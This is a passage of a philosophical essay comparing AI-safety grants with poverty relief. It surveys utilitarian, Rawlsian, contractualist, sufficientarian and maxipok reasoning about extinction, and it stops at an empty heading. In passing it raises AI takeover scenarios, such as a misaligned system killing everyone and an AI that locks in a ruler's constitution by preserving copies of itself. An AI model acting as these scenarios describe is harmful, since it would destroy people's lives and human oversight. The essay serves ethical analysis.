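Utilitarianism has the opposite problem of demanding too much saving. The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey calculated the best rate of saving in 1928, and Harsanyi reports that with reasonable-looking utility functions it may easily be much more than half of national income, because people make the sacrifice once but their successors can benefit for ever. An investment that yields 3% a year repays its cost within 34 years, and everything after that is a gain. Arrow points out that the present generation is a tiny part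 of all the people who will live over thousands of years, so if everyone's utility counts equally, we should save almost everything. Economists usually avoid this conclusion by giving each later generation less weight. Arrow thinks the results are closer to common sense but the weights are arbitrary.

Harsanyi also rejected such high savings, but he thought utilitarians could avoid them by estimating more realistically how much later people would gain. Investments can become obsolete, as when the United States and some European countries spent huge sums on canals just before railways made them almost useless. A rise in everybody's income doesn't give anyone higher status, and people who inherit great wealth may lose interest in serious work.

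Only the first of these reasons applies to preventing a catastrophe. Safety research on today's AI systems could become as useless as the canals if later systems work differently. But the value of staying alive doesn't depend on having higher status than one's neighbours, so a utilitarian could accept all of Harsanyi's corrections and still want to spend heavily on survival.

### Maximin across generations

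Picchio illustrates the choice with a table of each generation's general level of income and wealth. The last column is added here.

| | First generation | Second | Third | Later ones | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No saving | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Saving | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Maximin selects no saving because the first generation would lose one unit by saving, even though every later generation would gain. Arrow reaches the same result and adds that technological progress strengthens it. If later generations will be richer whatever happens, the earliest generation is the poorest, and maximin favors letting it use up some of its capital.

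Population growth changes this, because if nobody saves, a growing population has to share the same capital and each generation is poorer than the last. Arrow shows that, without technological progress, maximin then requires people to save enough to keep capital per person constant. The required saving rate equals the rate of population growth multiplied by the ratio of capital to annual output. If the population grows by 1% a year and the capital stock is worth three years' output, people should save 3% of their income.

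In *Intergenerational Equity and Exhaustible Resources* (1974), the economist Robert Solow applied maximin to an economy that uses a resource that runs out. In his model, maximin leads to the same level of consumption for every generation. People may use up the oil if they build enough machinery and other capital to make up for it. They can do this forever if capital contributes more to output than the resource does. Solow also recognized a drawback of the rule, that a society that starts poor has to stay poor.

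Maximin gives stranger results for catastrophes. Suppose every generation would have 5 units, and the present one could give up 0.1 for precautions. If a collapse would otherwise leave later generations with 1, maximin requires the precautions, since 4.9 is more than 1. But suppose that without the precautions everyone would become infertile, and the people now alive would live out their lives at 5. No later generations would exist to be counted, so the lowest level would be 5 without the precautions and 4.9 with them, and maximin would favour extinction.

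### Rawls's just savings principle

Rawls's *just savings principle* sets the share of income a society should save at each level of wealth. He wanted to avoid both zero saving and the enormous sacrifices that Ramsey's approach implies. A poor society saves a small share because saving is hard for it, and a richer one saves more. The aim is to build just institutions and the economy they need, and net saving may stop once these are firmly established. Rawls thought that a just society need not be rich, and that later generations are not entitled to a higher standard of living than earlier ones.

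To justify the principle, Rawls had to explain why the parties in the original position would agree to it. They all belong to the same generation but don't know which, and they care only about their own interests. Their agreement can't change how much their ancestors saved, so they have no reason to save anything. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls therefore has them represent family lines and care about their immediate descendants.

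Harsanyi considered it completely ad hoc for Rawls to make the parties egoists in every other respect, then give them considerable altruism towards future generations to avoid the conclusion that they would save nothing. Arrow asks why, if the parties may have family feelings, they may not also favour their own nation or envy their neighbours. He also points out that if concern for the future rested only on family ties, the parties would agree that only people with children should pay for schools.

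Rawls later came to think this version was defective. In his later work the parties again care only about themselves, but they must choose a rule that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. They ask how much they are prepared to save at each level of wealth if every generation follows the same schedule. A party who wants her ancestors to have saved a lot must therefore be willing to save a lot herself.

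This is a better argument, but it leaves out the first generation to save, which inherits nothing from earlier savers. Parties who use maximin will guard against being that generation by refusing to save. Picchio says they can't use Harsanyi's equal chances either, because nobody knows how many generations there will be. He proposes that they use *maximax*, the rule of choosing the option whose best outcome is best. He thinks this is reasonable when there are no probabilities, there is much to gain, and there is no outcome that people could hardly accept. Saving meets the last condition because the schedule requires little saving from a poor generation.

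A donor can't use this argument in the grant example. Maximax would select P (poverty relief), whose best outcome is 101, over A (work against an AI catastrophe), whose best is 100. But the example doesn't meet Picchio's last condition, because people can hardly accept extinction.

### A duty to prevent collapse

When net saving stops, the society still has a duty to maintain its just institutions and what they depend on. A country that let its courts, schools and power stations fall apart would fail in this duty. It would surely also fail if it let an AI system destroy them when it could have prevented this with bearable sacrifices. Rawls was writing about capital, not risks of this kind, so this application extends his principle, but the extension follows from the purpose he gives the principle.

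His later argument supports the extension, at least if some people survive the catastrophe. A party who might be born after civilisation had collapsed would want earlier generations to have taken precautions. The first generation also has less reason to complain than it did about saving, because people who prevent an AI catastrophe protect themselves as well as their descendants.

Precautions need not be expensive. The package that Shulman and Thornley propose for the United States would cost up to $40 billion a year, less than 0.2% of the country's income. Since Rawls asks less of poor societies, rich ones should pay most of the cost. Slowing AI development might deprive later generations of growth worth far more, but Rawls doesn't think they are entitled to that growth if their institutions are just. Poor or ill people alive today whom AI might help have a stronger objection to delay.

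### Saving for the future and helping the present poor

Rawls ranks the savings principle below the basic liberties and fair opportunity but above the difference principle. So a government may not raise the incomes of its poorest citizens by using up what later people will need for just institutions. If preventing a catastrophe is part of the duty to save, it also takes priority over these gains for the poor.

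Wall argues in *Just Savings and the Difference Principle* that the reasons for the savings principle count against the difference principle and support a less egalitarian one. Picchio describes this alternative as giving priority to badly off people while allowing large gains for others to outweigh some sacrifice by them. This seems reasonable, because if poor people today may have to give something up for richer people in the future, it is hard to see why no gain to richer people alive today could justify a similar sacrifice.

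Taken literally, Rawls's ranking would also require a government to fund A even if A raised the chance that just institutions survive by only one in a billion and the same money would greatly help the country's poor. Harsanyi objected to this kind of continuity violation in maximin. Rawls could avoid it by appealing to his limit on what any generation must bear, but applying that limit requires comparing the size of the burden with how much it achieves.

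The ranking also concerns only the poor within a society, while most of the people P would help live abroad. They fall under the duty of assistance instead, which has the same target and cut-off as the savings principle. Paden, in *Rawls's Just Savings Principle and the Sense of Justice*, brings the duty and the principle even closer by suggesting that we treat future generations as outsiders and help them become members of a just society.

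On that view, a child in a burdened society today and a child born in 2100 have the same kind of claim. The child today already lacks just institutions, while the later child may well have them unless there is a catastrophe. A donor who accepts the view should therefore compare AI safety with grants for courts and health ministries. Bed nets fall under the separate natural duty to help people in need, which Rawls doesn't rank against the savings principle.

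### Extinction with nobody left to wrong

In the cases so far, some people survive and live in the ruins. Suppose instead that everyone agrees to have no more children, and the last generation dies of old age under just institutions. Nobody then inherits unjust institutions or a ruined economy.

Rawls's later argument gives the parties little reason to object. A party knows that she exists, so she knows that no earlier generation let humanity die out. From her point of view, any money her ancestors spent purely on preventing extinction was wasted, and she would rather they had spent it on schools. She would think differently if she counted never existing as a loss, as one version of Harsanyi's observer does. A party who represented a family line might want the line to continue, but Rawls would then be assuming the concern for survival that he needed to justify.

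Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What’s wrong with human extinction?*, considers the question as a contractualist. She examines four reasons for thinking extinction wrong:

1. It would prevent millions of people from being born.
2. It would end rational life and civilisation.
3. It would cause existing people pain or death.
4. It would cause them psychological trauma.

She accepts only the last two. People who never exist have no complaint, and no individual can complain about the loss of civilisation in itself. On this view, an AI system that killed everyone would do terrible wrong to eight billion people, and forced infertility would wrong those it left in despair. If everyone chose not to have children and nobody minded humanity ending, no one would be wronged.

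In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) reject the assumption that possible people can't be harmed by never existing. If they are right, people who never exist because of extinction could have complaints, though contractualists may still discount those complaints heavily because each possible person is so unlikely to exist.

Kaczmarek and Beard also argue, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, that extinction would wrong people who are already dead. They say our forebears gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, and that dying out would make those sacrifices less worthwhile, even if we all agreed to it. On this view, Rawls's first savers have a complaint, since they saved for benefits they never received. But their saving has already helped many generations, so extinction wouldn't make it pointless. People have also made sacrifices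 for empires that their descendants were right to give up, so a sacrifice alone can't oblige later people to continue a project.

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) contrasts two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. One is to maximise the number of happy lives. This conflicts with the *intuition of neutrality*, the common view that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. The other is that humanity has *final value*, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that sustaining it is the right response to this value. We might say the same of an animal species or a great work of art.

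Frick also discusses Broome's objection that this kind of neutrality is greedy. Preventing an AI catastrophe would save eight billion people, which is good, and allow future people to exist, which is supposedly neutral, so the result should be good overall. But if "neutral" means that we can't rank a world with the extra people against one without them, that uncertainty can spread to the whole comparison, and we might be unable to say that saving everyone was better than letting them die.

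If humanity has final value, we have a reason to prevent even a painless extinction, whether or not it would wrong anyone. Frick can therefore agree with Finneron-Burns that possible people have no complaint. But a donor needs to know how strong this reason is compared with a child's claim to a net. She can't measure its strength by counting future lives, since a much smaller population might preserve humanity just as well.

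She also has to decide what "humanity" is. In *‘Humanity’*, a later paper, Finneron-Burns notes that philosophers use the word in many different ways. If it means our species, its value ends when we die out. If it means rational life and culture, AI systems that outlived us might preserve some of it, and a donor would have less of Frick's kind of reason to stop them from replacing us. She would still have the reason Finneron-Burns accepts, which is that they might kill eight billion people to do it.

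## Thresholds of enough and the extinction problem

Rawls lets a society stop saving for its descendants once they can sustain just institutions, and stop aiding other societies once they can do the same. *Sufficientarianism*, the view that what matters, or matters most, is that people have enough, sets a similar threshold for individual lives. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave its best-known statement in 1987. He thought that having equal amounts has no moral importance in itself, so once everybody has enough, we needn't care that some people have more.

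Casal (2024), in *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future*, splits the usual version of sufficientarianism into two claims. The *positive thesis* is that each person should have enough to avoid deprivation. The *negative thesis* is that no further distributive principle, such as equality or priority to the worse off, is relevant. The philosopher Roger Crisp defends both claims by arguing that an impartial spectator would feel compassion for a hungry child, but not for a rich man who has less than his even richer neighbour.

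The negative thesis is more controversial. *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism* quotes Casal's objection that Frankfurt never shows why it doesn't matter how unequally people share the surplus once everyone has enough. If a country found oil after abolishing poverty, it would still seem unfair to give all the money to one family. Timmer (2021) describes a weaker alternative, the *shift thesis*, on which our reasons change at the threshold but don't disappear. For example, we might give priority to the worse off below the line and maximise the total above it.

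### Counting people and adding up shortfalls

To apply these ideas to the two grants, we can return to the world of ten people and set the threshold at 30 units of lifetime welfare, or roughly 30 good years.

| Future | Lifetime welfare, lowest first | People below 30 | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe, no aid | 2, 20, 20, then seven at 80 | 3 | 48 |
| No catastrophe, aid | 20, 20, 20, then seven at 80 | 3 | 30 |
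| Catastrophe | 2, 2, 10, 10, then six at 40 | 4 | 96 |

A donor who counts only how many people are below the line has no reason to fund P (poverty relief) here, because the child gains 18 good years but still doesn't reach 30. This donor would rather take somebody from 29 to 30, and so will tend to pass over the worst off, who are the hardest to lift across the line.

Adding up the shortfalls avoids this because it counts all 18 years. It also avoids a strange result of leximin, under which a donor would choose aid over preventing a certain catastrophe if the aid gave the two dying children one extra year each. In that case, the total shortfall would be 94 under aid and 48 under prevention, so a donor who minimises it would prevent the catastrophe.

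We also have to decide how much more a unit of benefit counts below the line than above it. In *Enough for the Future*, Meyer and Roser (2009) distinguish two answers. In *weak sufficientarianism*, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and this extra weight falls to zero at the line. A large enough benefit to people above the line can still outweigh a small one to people below it. In *strong sufficientarianism*, people below the line have lexical priority, meaning that even the smallest benefit to them outweighs any benefit to people above it.

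Strong sufficientarianism has harsh implications. In the example, the catastrophe takes 40 years from each of six secure people, 240 units in total, but leaves them all with more than 30. Those 240 units therefore count for less than one extra year for one of the poor adults. Meyer and Roser mention the philosopher Richard Arneson's objection that any such line will be arbitrary. It is hard to believe that a person with 29.9 good years has an absolute claim against a person with 30.1.

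Giving lexical priority to people below the line is also expensive. *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum* (2024) points out that rare diseases and freak accidents will always push some people below it, so a society that followed this rule would spend all its discretionary income on harder and harder cases, until nobody had anything above the minimum. A donor who followed the rule could still fund A (work against an AI catastrophe), because a catastrophe would push people below the line too, but she would have to ignore most of what it would do to everybody else.

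### Where the line lies

So far the line of 30 has been arbitrary. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026) describes two lines that the philosopher Robert Huseby has used. A person at the lower line can subsist and has met her basic needs, while a person at the upper line is content with her life. In Huseby's 2010 version, everyone below the upper line lacks enough, and those below the lower line may deserve priority. In his 2020 version, the positive thesis applies only to the lower line and the negative thesis only to the upper one, which leaves room for other principles in between.

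*Basic Needs and Sufficiency* sets the standard for future people at meeting needs such as drinkable water, food and health care. Crisp's standard is much higher. Casal reports that Crisp gives absolute priority to beings, including animals, until they have had 80 years of high-quality life.

The choice of threshold changes who lacks enough. Most people in rich countries are well above a subsistence line, but some of them are too lonely or ill to be content, while a farmer on $3 a day might be content. The choice also changes how the two grants compare. The last column of the next table shows how much a $5.5 million grant to A would have to cut extinction risk to reduce the total shortfall by as much as the same grant for nets, counting only people now alive. It assumes that the ten people represent the world's eight billion, and that the grant for nets saves 1,000 children like the one in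 the example.

| Line | People below: no aid / aid / catastrophe | Shortfall that aid removes | Shortfall that a catastrophe adds | Cut in risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 / 0 / 2 | 8 | 8 | 1 in 800,000 |
| 30 | 3 / 3 / 4 | 18 | 48 | 1 in 2.1 million |
| 60 | 3 / 3 / 10 | 18 | 198 | 1 in 8.8 million |
| 80 | 3 / 3 / 10 | 18 | 338 | 1 in 15 million |

A higher line favours preventing extinction. The nets give each child at most 18 units wherever we draw the line, but a line of 80 also counts what the secure people lose by dying at 40, which a line of 10 ignores. The exact figures depend on invented lives, but the pattern should hold wherever nets save very poor children and most other people are comfortable. A donor who thinks of "enough" as bare subsistence therefore has a better case for nets than one who shares Crisp's standard.

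### When later generations count

This leaves out people not yet born. Suppose humanity survives and each later generation has ten people with the same lives as in the first row, including the child who dies at two. Each generation then adds three people below the line of 30 and a shortfall of 48. After a catastrophe, there are no later generations to add to either total.

| Later generations | People below: survival | People below: extinction | Shortfall: survival | Shortfall: extinction |
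|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 48 | 96 |
| One | 6 | 4 | 96 | 96 |
| Two | 9 | 4 | 144 | 96 |
| Ten | 33 | 4 | 528 | 96 |

If the donor counts the people who fall short, extinction comes out better once one later generation is included. If she adds up their shortfalls, extinction ties with survival when one later generation is included and comes out better with two. The seven people in each generation who live to 80 make no difference, because they have no shortfall. Casal briefly notes this problem, saying that human extinction would be one way to avoid a future full of deprived people.

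Later generations may be richer. If each had a shortfall of 4 instead of 48, the total shortfall if humanity survives would be 88 after ten of them, still below the catastrophe's 96, but it would exceed 96 after thirteen. If humanity lasts long enough, even a very small shortfall per generation will add up to more than a catastrophe causes. Progress therefore only postpones the problem unless the shortfall falls to zero, and Casal accepts that we can't secure enough for everyone, since some patients are beyond help.

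Some people accept conclusions of this kind. The Center for Reducing Suffering describes a theory by the philosopher Clark Wolf that ranks outcomes first by how much misery they contain and uses other principles only to break ties. Someone can fall short of a good life without being miserable, so fewer future people would count against survival on Wolf's theory, but some surely would. Knutsson goes further, saying that adding beings never makes things better and that the best population size is zero. Most people who care about poverty don't believe this. They want people to go on existing and all have enough.

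### Early deaths and average shortfalls

One reply is that extinction is a great deprivation, because it kills people before they have had enough. This is a good reason to measure whole lives rather than yearly incomes. If we only counted people living on less than $3 a day, a catastrophe that killed everyone would count as ending extreme poverty.

But the example already includes early deaths, which is why the shortfall jumps from 48 to 96. That jump happens once, while the shortfalls of later generations keep accumulating. Raising the line to 80 doesn't help either. The catastrophe then leaves a shortfall of 536, but each generation has a shortfall of 198 if humanity survives, so extinction still counts as better once there are two later generations. And if humanity ended because everyone became infertile, nobody would die early, so even one later person below the line would count in favour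 of extinction.

A donor could instead minimise the average shortfall. This is 4.8 per person if humanity survives, however many generations follow, and 9.6 if the catastrophe happens, so survival is better, as most of us would expect. However, on this version extinction is better if later generations will have an average shortfall well above 9.6, even if most of their members live to 80. Additional deprivation can also count as an improvement. If we add ten people to the catastrophe world who each fall short by 5, the average drops from 9.6 to 7.3, although ten more people lack enough. In the infertility case, whether humanity should survive would depend on whether our descendants' average shortfall was slightly above or slightly below our own.

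### People who are never born

Another reply is that we should consider only people who can have a complaint. The Uehiro Centre's *How important is population ethics* (2014) explains the *person-affecting* view, on which improving people's lives makes the world better but creating extra happy people does not. Like Finneron-Burns's contractualism, this view gives us no reason to continue humanity for the sake of people who would otherwise never be born. The relevant question is whether future people who lack enough could complain about having been born.

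Many philosophers would say that some of them could. *Population ethics with thresholds* defines the *Asymmetry* as the view that we ought to avoid creating bad lives but needn't create good ones. If "bad" means below the threshold, this makes the extinction problem worse, because we would have a reason to prevent the three poor lives in each generation but no reason to allow the seven good ones.

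Meyer and Roser face this issue because they think sufficiency is the right standard for what we owe to future people. They begin with the *non-identity problem*. Suppose we use up the world's resources and leave our descendants poor. The policy also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who grow up poor would never have existed under a more careful policy. It is hard to say we made them worse off. Meyer and Roser answer that an act can also harm people by causing or allowing them to fall below a threshold, regardless of what would otherwise have happened.

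They apply this to a woman with a disease that would give any child she conceives now a slight handicap. If she first has three months of treatment, she can have a different, healthy child. A child conceived now would still have a life above the threshold, so she wouldn't harm him by conceiving him, although she may have other reasons to wait. She would harm him if his life would fall below the threshold.

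They also think the priority view, which gives benefits more weight the worse off their recipients are, would demand too much of us, because trivial gains for enough future people could outweigh severe losses for us. We can predict that people in 2200 will need food and water, but not how their lives will compare in other ways, because we don't know what technology they will have or what they will choose to value. *Intergenerational justice and freedom from deprivation* adds that someone can accept sufficiency between generations without accepting it among people alive at the same time. A donor could therefore apply another principle to today's poor and sufficiency to their descendants.

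These are good reasons for thinking that future people should have enough if they exist, but they don't show whether anyone should exist. Meyer and Roser say that we can't compare the value of a person's life with the value of never existing, and that duties of justice can't explain why we care that there be future people at all. On their account, a violent catastrophe would wrong those it killed, but we can't rank a painless end to humanity against its continuation as a matter of justice.

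Their definition of harm could even be a problem for a donor who prevents extinction. If she succeeds, some people born afterwards will fall below the threshold, and she has in a sense allowed this. The best response is to separate complaints about how one is treated from complaints about having been born. A man who has 20 good years and is glad to have lived may object that others left him poor when they could have helped, but he has no obvious objection to having been born. If we accept this, only lives that are not worth living count against survival, and shortfalls count only when we decide how to treat people who will exist anyway. That solves most of the extinction problem, though the donor then needs two thresholds, one for how to treat people and a much lower one for whether it is bad that they exist.

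### Critical-level sufficientarianism

The replies so far try to stop poor lives from counting against survival. We could also let good lives count in its favour. *Critical-level utilitarianism* does this by measuring everyone's welfare from a fixed level c. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) gives the formula, which we can write as

V = (w1 − c) + (w2 − c) + … + (wn − c)

Here w1 to wn are the welfare levels of everyone who ever lives. Adding a person whose welfare is above c makes the world better, adding one below c makes it worse, and adding one at exactly c makes no difference. When c is 0, this is ordinary total utility. One reason to set c higher is to avoid favouring huge populations whose lives are barely worth living.

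Kamaga, Cato and Bossert (2021), in *Critical-level Sufficientarianism*, combine this approach with a threshold of enough. Their principles depend on people's gains and losses relative to the threshold, after a transformation that allows a unit of welfare to count differently at different levels. If we leave out the transformation and give people below the line lexical priority, a simple rule of this kind works as follows:

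1. Add up the shortfalls of everyone below the threshold. Call the total D.
2. Add up the amounts by which everyone else exceeds the threshold. Call this E.
3. Choose the outcome with the lower D. If there is a tie, choose the one with the higher E.

In the example, each generation without aid has a D of 48 and an E of 350, since seven people exceed 30 by 50 units each. The catastrophe leaves a D of 96 and an E of 60. Under this rule, adding a person with more than 30 units improves the world, because D stays the same and E rises. If later generations were free of deprivation, the rule would favour survival, while a donor who only looked at shortfalls would be indifferent to adding them. But D takes priority, so adding one person with 29 units makes the world worse even if a million others with 80 units are added with her. After two later generations like those in the example, the rule ranks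 extinction above survival, as adding up shortfalls did.

The extinction problem therefore comes from lexical priority. Without it, we can give each unit of shortfall a weight k and score an outcome as E − k × D. With k at 5, a generation scores 350 − 240 = 110, and the catastrophe scores 60 − 480 = −420. Each later generation adds another 110, so survival is better however long it lasts. With k at 8, a generation scores −34, so extinction is better if survival would bring twenty or more later generations. The ranking can reverse once k is above about 7.3, because each generation's score is then negative.

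This seems a more reasonable way to disagree about extinction than the earlier versions. Someone who would give up seven extra good years for the comfortable to spare the deprived one year of shortfall wants humanity to go on. Someone who would give up eight wants it to go on only if the future will be better than the present. Still, when k is 5, a life with 20 good years counts as a loss of 50, even if the person who lives it is very glad to be alive. Lowering the line to the point where life stops being worth living would avoid this, but then the line would no longer represent having enough.

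### Enough people with enough

We could also aim for the largest possible number of people above the line, a view Casal attributes to the philosopher Edward Page. Survival is then much the better outcome, with seven people above the line in every generation, against six in total after a catastrophe. But people below the line no longer count, so a generation in which one person flourishes and 999 are destitute would count as better than having no later generation.

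Casal's own solution is a duty to leave enough for *enough others*. Humanity should keep enough people above the threshold to last and to continue its valuable projects. Beyond that size she sees reasons against growth, because every birth carries some risk that the new person will lack enough and that others will then have a demanding duty to help. Her view fits common opinion well, since it implies that even a painless extinction would be wrong but doesn't require us to fill the planet with people.

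However, this duty doesn't follow from the idea that everyone should have enough. Casal bases it on the value of what humanity does, much as Frick appealed to humanity's final value. Casal leaves open whether extinction would be better than a future in which everyone permanently lacked enough. If the donor expects such a future, she can't fulfil the duty to leave enough people above the line, so that duty doesn't settle the question.

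### The grants under each version

The next table applies the main versions to the ten people, with the line set at 30. The last column compares a catastrophe with a long future in which every generation is like the present one.

| What the donor goes by | No catastrophe coming: does aid help? | Certain catastrophe, people now alive | Catastrophe or a long future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people below the line | No | Prevent it | Catastrophe |
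| Total shortfall | Yes | Prevent it | Catastrophe |
| Total shortfall, ties broken by E | Yes | Prevent it | Catastrophe |
| Average shortfall | Yes | Prevent it | Long future |
| Number of people above the line | No | Prevent it | Long future |
| E − 5 × D | Yes | Prevent it | Long future |
| Shortfalls of people who will exist anyway | Yes | Prevent it | Long future, for the sake of people now alive |

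The last version doesn't count later people, so it can't rank a painless end to humanity against a long future. Since the donor's grant makes only a small difference to the risk, her choice depends on the figures for nets. With a line of 30, she should fund A if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than one in 2.1 million, and P otherwise.

Alarmingly, the versions that prefer the catastrophe to a long future select P because they treat successful AI safety work as harmful. A donor who followed them consistently would have to support something like Pettigrew's Quiet End Foundation. She might also have to stop funding bed nets, because a child who survives malaria may have descendants, some of whom will fall below the threshold.

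With E − 5 × D, counting future people strengthens the case for A. If we count only people now alive, the grant would have to cut the risk by one in 4.7 million to match the nets. If we also count ten more generations of eight billion people each, with lives like those in the example, a cut of about one in 14 million is enough.

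## Maxipok: securing survival as good enough

Bostrom's *maxipok* rule applies a threshold to humanity's whole future instead of to each person's life. Under this rule, when we pursue the impartial good, we should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. In 2003 he told risk-neutral utilitarians to make reducing existential risk their priority "number one, two, three and four". In a more guarded 2013 article, he describes maxipok as at best a rule of thumb.

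To apply the rule, a donor adds up the probabilities of each option's OK outcomes. In the grant example, a grant to A (work against an AI catastrophe) leads to an OK outcome in states 1 and 2, so its total is 0.90 + 0.02 = 0.92. A grant to P (poverty relief) does so only in state 1, so its total is 0.90, and Maxipok selects A.

Maxipok gives the same result as maximising expected utility when every OK outcome has a utility of 1 and every other outcome has a utility of 0. The good that aid does then has no effect on the choice. If aid did 1,000 units of good instead of 1, P would have an expected utility of 1,090 against A's 92, but maxipok would still select A. It would also select A if the grant cut the risk by only one in a trillion, as long as safety research was more likely to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one.

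Unlike maximin, maxipok doesn't rule out A just because A might fail, and it ranks a larger cut in risk above a smaller one. It also avoids the extinction problem that sufficientarians face, because Bostrom sets a single threshold for humanity instead of one for each person. A long future can be above that threshold no matter how many individuals would fall below a personal one.

But the rule ignores differences between outcomes on the same side of the line, including the bad side. In the version of the example with a state of mass suffering, grant W always prevents the suffering but leaves humanity extinct instead. W has the highest expected utility, but its chance of an OK outcome is only 0.89, the same as P's, while A's is 0.91. Maxipok therefore selects A, and gives preventing a future far worse than extinction the same rank as buying mosquito nets.

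### Bostrom's figures

Ignoring the good that aid does is reasonable if the future is so valuable that almost any reduction in existential risk is worth more. Bostrom argues that it is by estimating how many people could live in the future. His most conservative scenario has 10^16 future lives on Earth, and his estimate rises to 10^52 if people settle space and run minds on computers.

These figures assume that the donor is neutral about risk and maximises total utility, so that creating a happy life is good in the way that saving one is. The larger figure also assumes that minds on computers matter morally. If the donor counts only the eight billion people now alive, the tiny cut in risk that saves a hundred million lives in expectation in Bostrom's Earth scenario saves only 80, and the 1,000 lives that a $5.5 million grant for nets would save are no longer negligible.

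Thorstad's corrections for later dangers and falling birth rates also shrink the figures. Maxipok still selects the same grant, because its calculation doesn't include the size of the future, but the corrections weaken the reason for leaving out the good that aid does.

### Better and worse futures without a catastrophe

Maxipok also treats all OK outcomes as equally good. In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) objected that Bostrom had shown only that humanity's long-term potential is extremely important. Reducing existential risk is one way to protect that potential, but many other actions might affect it.

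*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, develops this objection. In its main example, terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone, and governments could eliminate a 1% risk of extinction by forming a strong world government. That government would also lock in authoritarian control and reduce the value of the future by 5% for as long as civilisation lasted. If the future is otherwise worth 100, its expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it, but following maxipok would mean forming it.

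MacAskill and Assadi split an act's effect into two parts. Let p0 be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if the donor does nothing, and v0 the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. Let p1 and v1 be the same quantities if she acts. The act then adds

(p1 − p0) × v0 + p1 × (v1 − v0)

They call the first part its *existential impact* and the second its *trajectory impact*. The world government has an existential impact of 1 and a trajectory impact of −5. The next table applies the formula to the grant example. It also adds an imaginary grant T, which funds work on lasting institutions and makes the future 3% better if humanity survives.

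| Grant | Chance of an OK outcome | Average value of an OK outcome | Existential impact | Trajectory impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 100 | – | – |
| A: work against AI catastrophe | 0.92 | 100 | 2 | 0 |
| P: poverty relief | 0.90 | 101 | 0 | 0.9 |
| T: lasting institutions | 0.90 | 103 | 0 | 2.7 |

(Aid adds another 0.1 through the good it does before a catastrophe, which the formula leaves out because it gives every catastrophe the same value.) T does more good than A, although it doesn't raise the chance of survival. It would do more good than A if it improved the surviving future by anything over about 2.2%. Both sets of figures are invented, but they show the good a donor could miss by following maxipok.

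### Are futures all or nothing?

Bostrom's answer to Beckstead was that the concept of existential risk is most useful if the likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if they vary continuously. MacAskill and Assadi turn this into an assumption they call *Dichotomy*, which they define as the claim that the value of the future will almost certainly be either close to zero or very high, and that nothing we do can move it anywhere else. If that is true, grants like T hardly exist, and reducing existential risk is the only good way to improve the long-term future.

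One argument for Dichotomy, which Bostrom suggested, is that any sufficiently good civilisation will keep improving until it is close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi reply with the example of an immortal dictator who controls the whole world. He might learn what is right and not care, or he might avoid hearing the arguments at all. Even if people have more wealth than they can enjoy and spend the rest on moral causes, those causes may be misguided, such as building endless temples to a favourite god.

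Another argument is that there may be a limit to how good a future can be. If a hundred billion people living free and happy lives on an unspoiled Earth would already be close to that limit, most surviving civilisations might get near it. But MacAskill and Assadi doubt that badness has a similar limit, since adding more suffering always makes a terrible world worse. With about 10^22 star systems within reach, the worst future could then be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best one is good. Even a minuscule chance of that future would make survival bad in expectation, so a donor who accepted this argument might, like Pettigrew's donor, have to promote extinction.

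MacAskill and Assadi are more open to the possibility that the best use of resources is vastly better than nearly all other likely uses. If so, only a civilisation that put its resources to that use would have a future worth much. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. But few people would give up ten years as good as their best moments for a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic because we know so little about the experiences future beings could have.

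Even if one use of resources is vastly better than the rest, different groups may control different shares of those resources. Suppose one group uses its share in the best way and the others waste theirs. The future is then worth 30% of the maximum if that group controls 30%, and 60% if it controls 60%. A donor who slightly increased that group's share would make the future slightly better without preventing a catastrophe.

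Moral uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy. Suppose a donor thinks it equally likely that every surviving civilisation ends up worth about 100 and that one could end up anywhere from 0 to 100. She should then expect many futures to fall in between. MacAskill and Assadi admit that this argument may fail if the best futures are far better on the all-or-nothing view, because that view could then dominate her calculation even if she thought it unlikely. They answer that an even more extreme and less likely view would then dominate that one, and so on without end. That is a good reason not to let the highest stakes decide between moral views, though a sceptic could raise a similar worry about Bostrom's 10^52 lives.

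### What could last

One might accept that futures in which humanity survives differ in value and still doubt that anyone today can affect which one we get. In an earlier article, *Beyond Maxipok*, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt describes this doubt as the basis for the rule as he understands it. The effects of most acts become unpredictable after a while, but extinction is permanent, so we can aim to avoid it.

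MacAskill and Assadi point out that this reasoning supports a narrower rule than maxipok. If only extinction has lasting effects, we should maximise the chance that some civilisation of human origin survives. A misaligned AI system that killed everyone might build such a civilisation, so the narrower rule gives little reason to work on alignment.

MacAskill and Assadi also think that outcomes other than extinction could last. A ruler could have an AI system enforce a constitution, and the system could store copies of itself in many places and check them against the original to make sure its goals hadn't changed. If groups settle different star systems, the distances may make each system so easy to defend that the first division of space becomes permanent. They think some permanent arrangement is at least as likely this century as extinction. Smaller events could affect such an arrangement.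 For example, a dictator who expected to hold power for ten years might use them to secure another twenty, and get advanced AI in that time.

They therefore want people who care about the long term to work on what they call grand challenges, in which decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Their suggestions include spreading power over AI among many countries and companies, making major treaties expire unless governments renew them, and temporarily banning claims to resources in space. They still consider work on existential risk important.

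### Replies to MacAskill and Assadi

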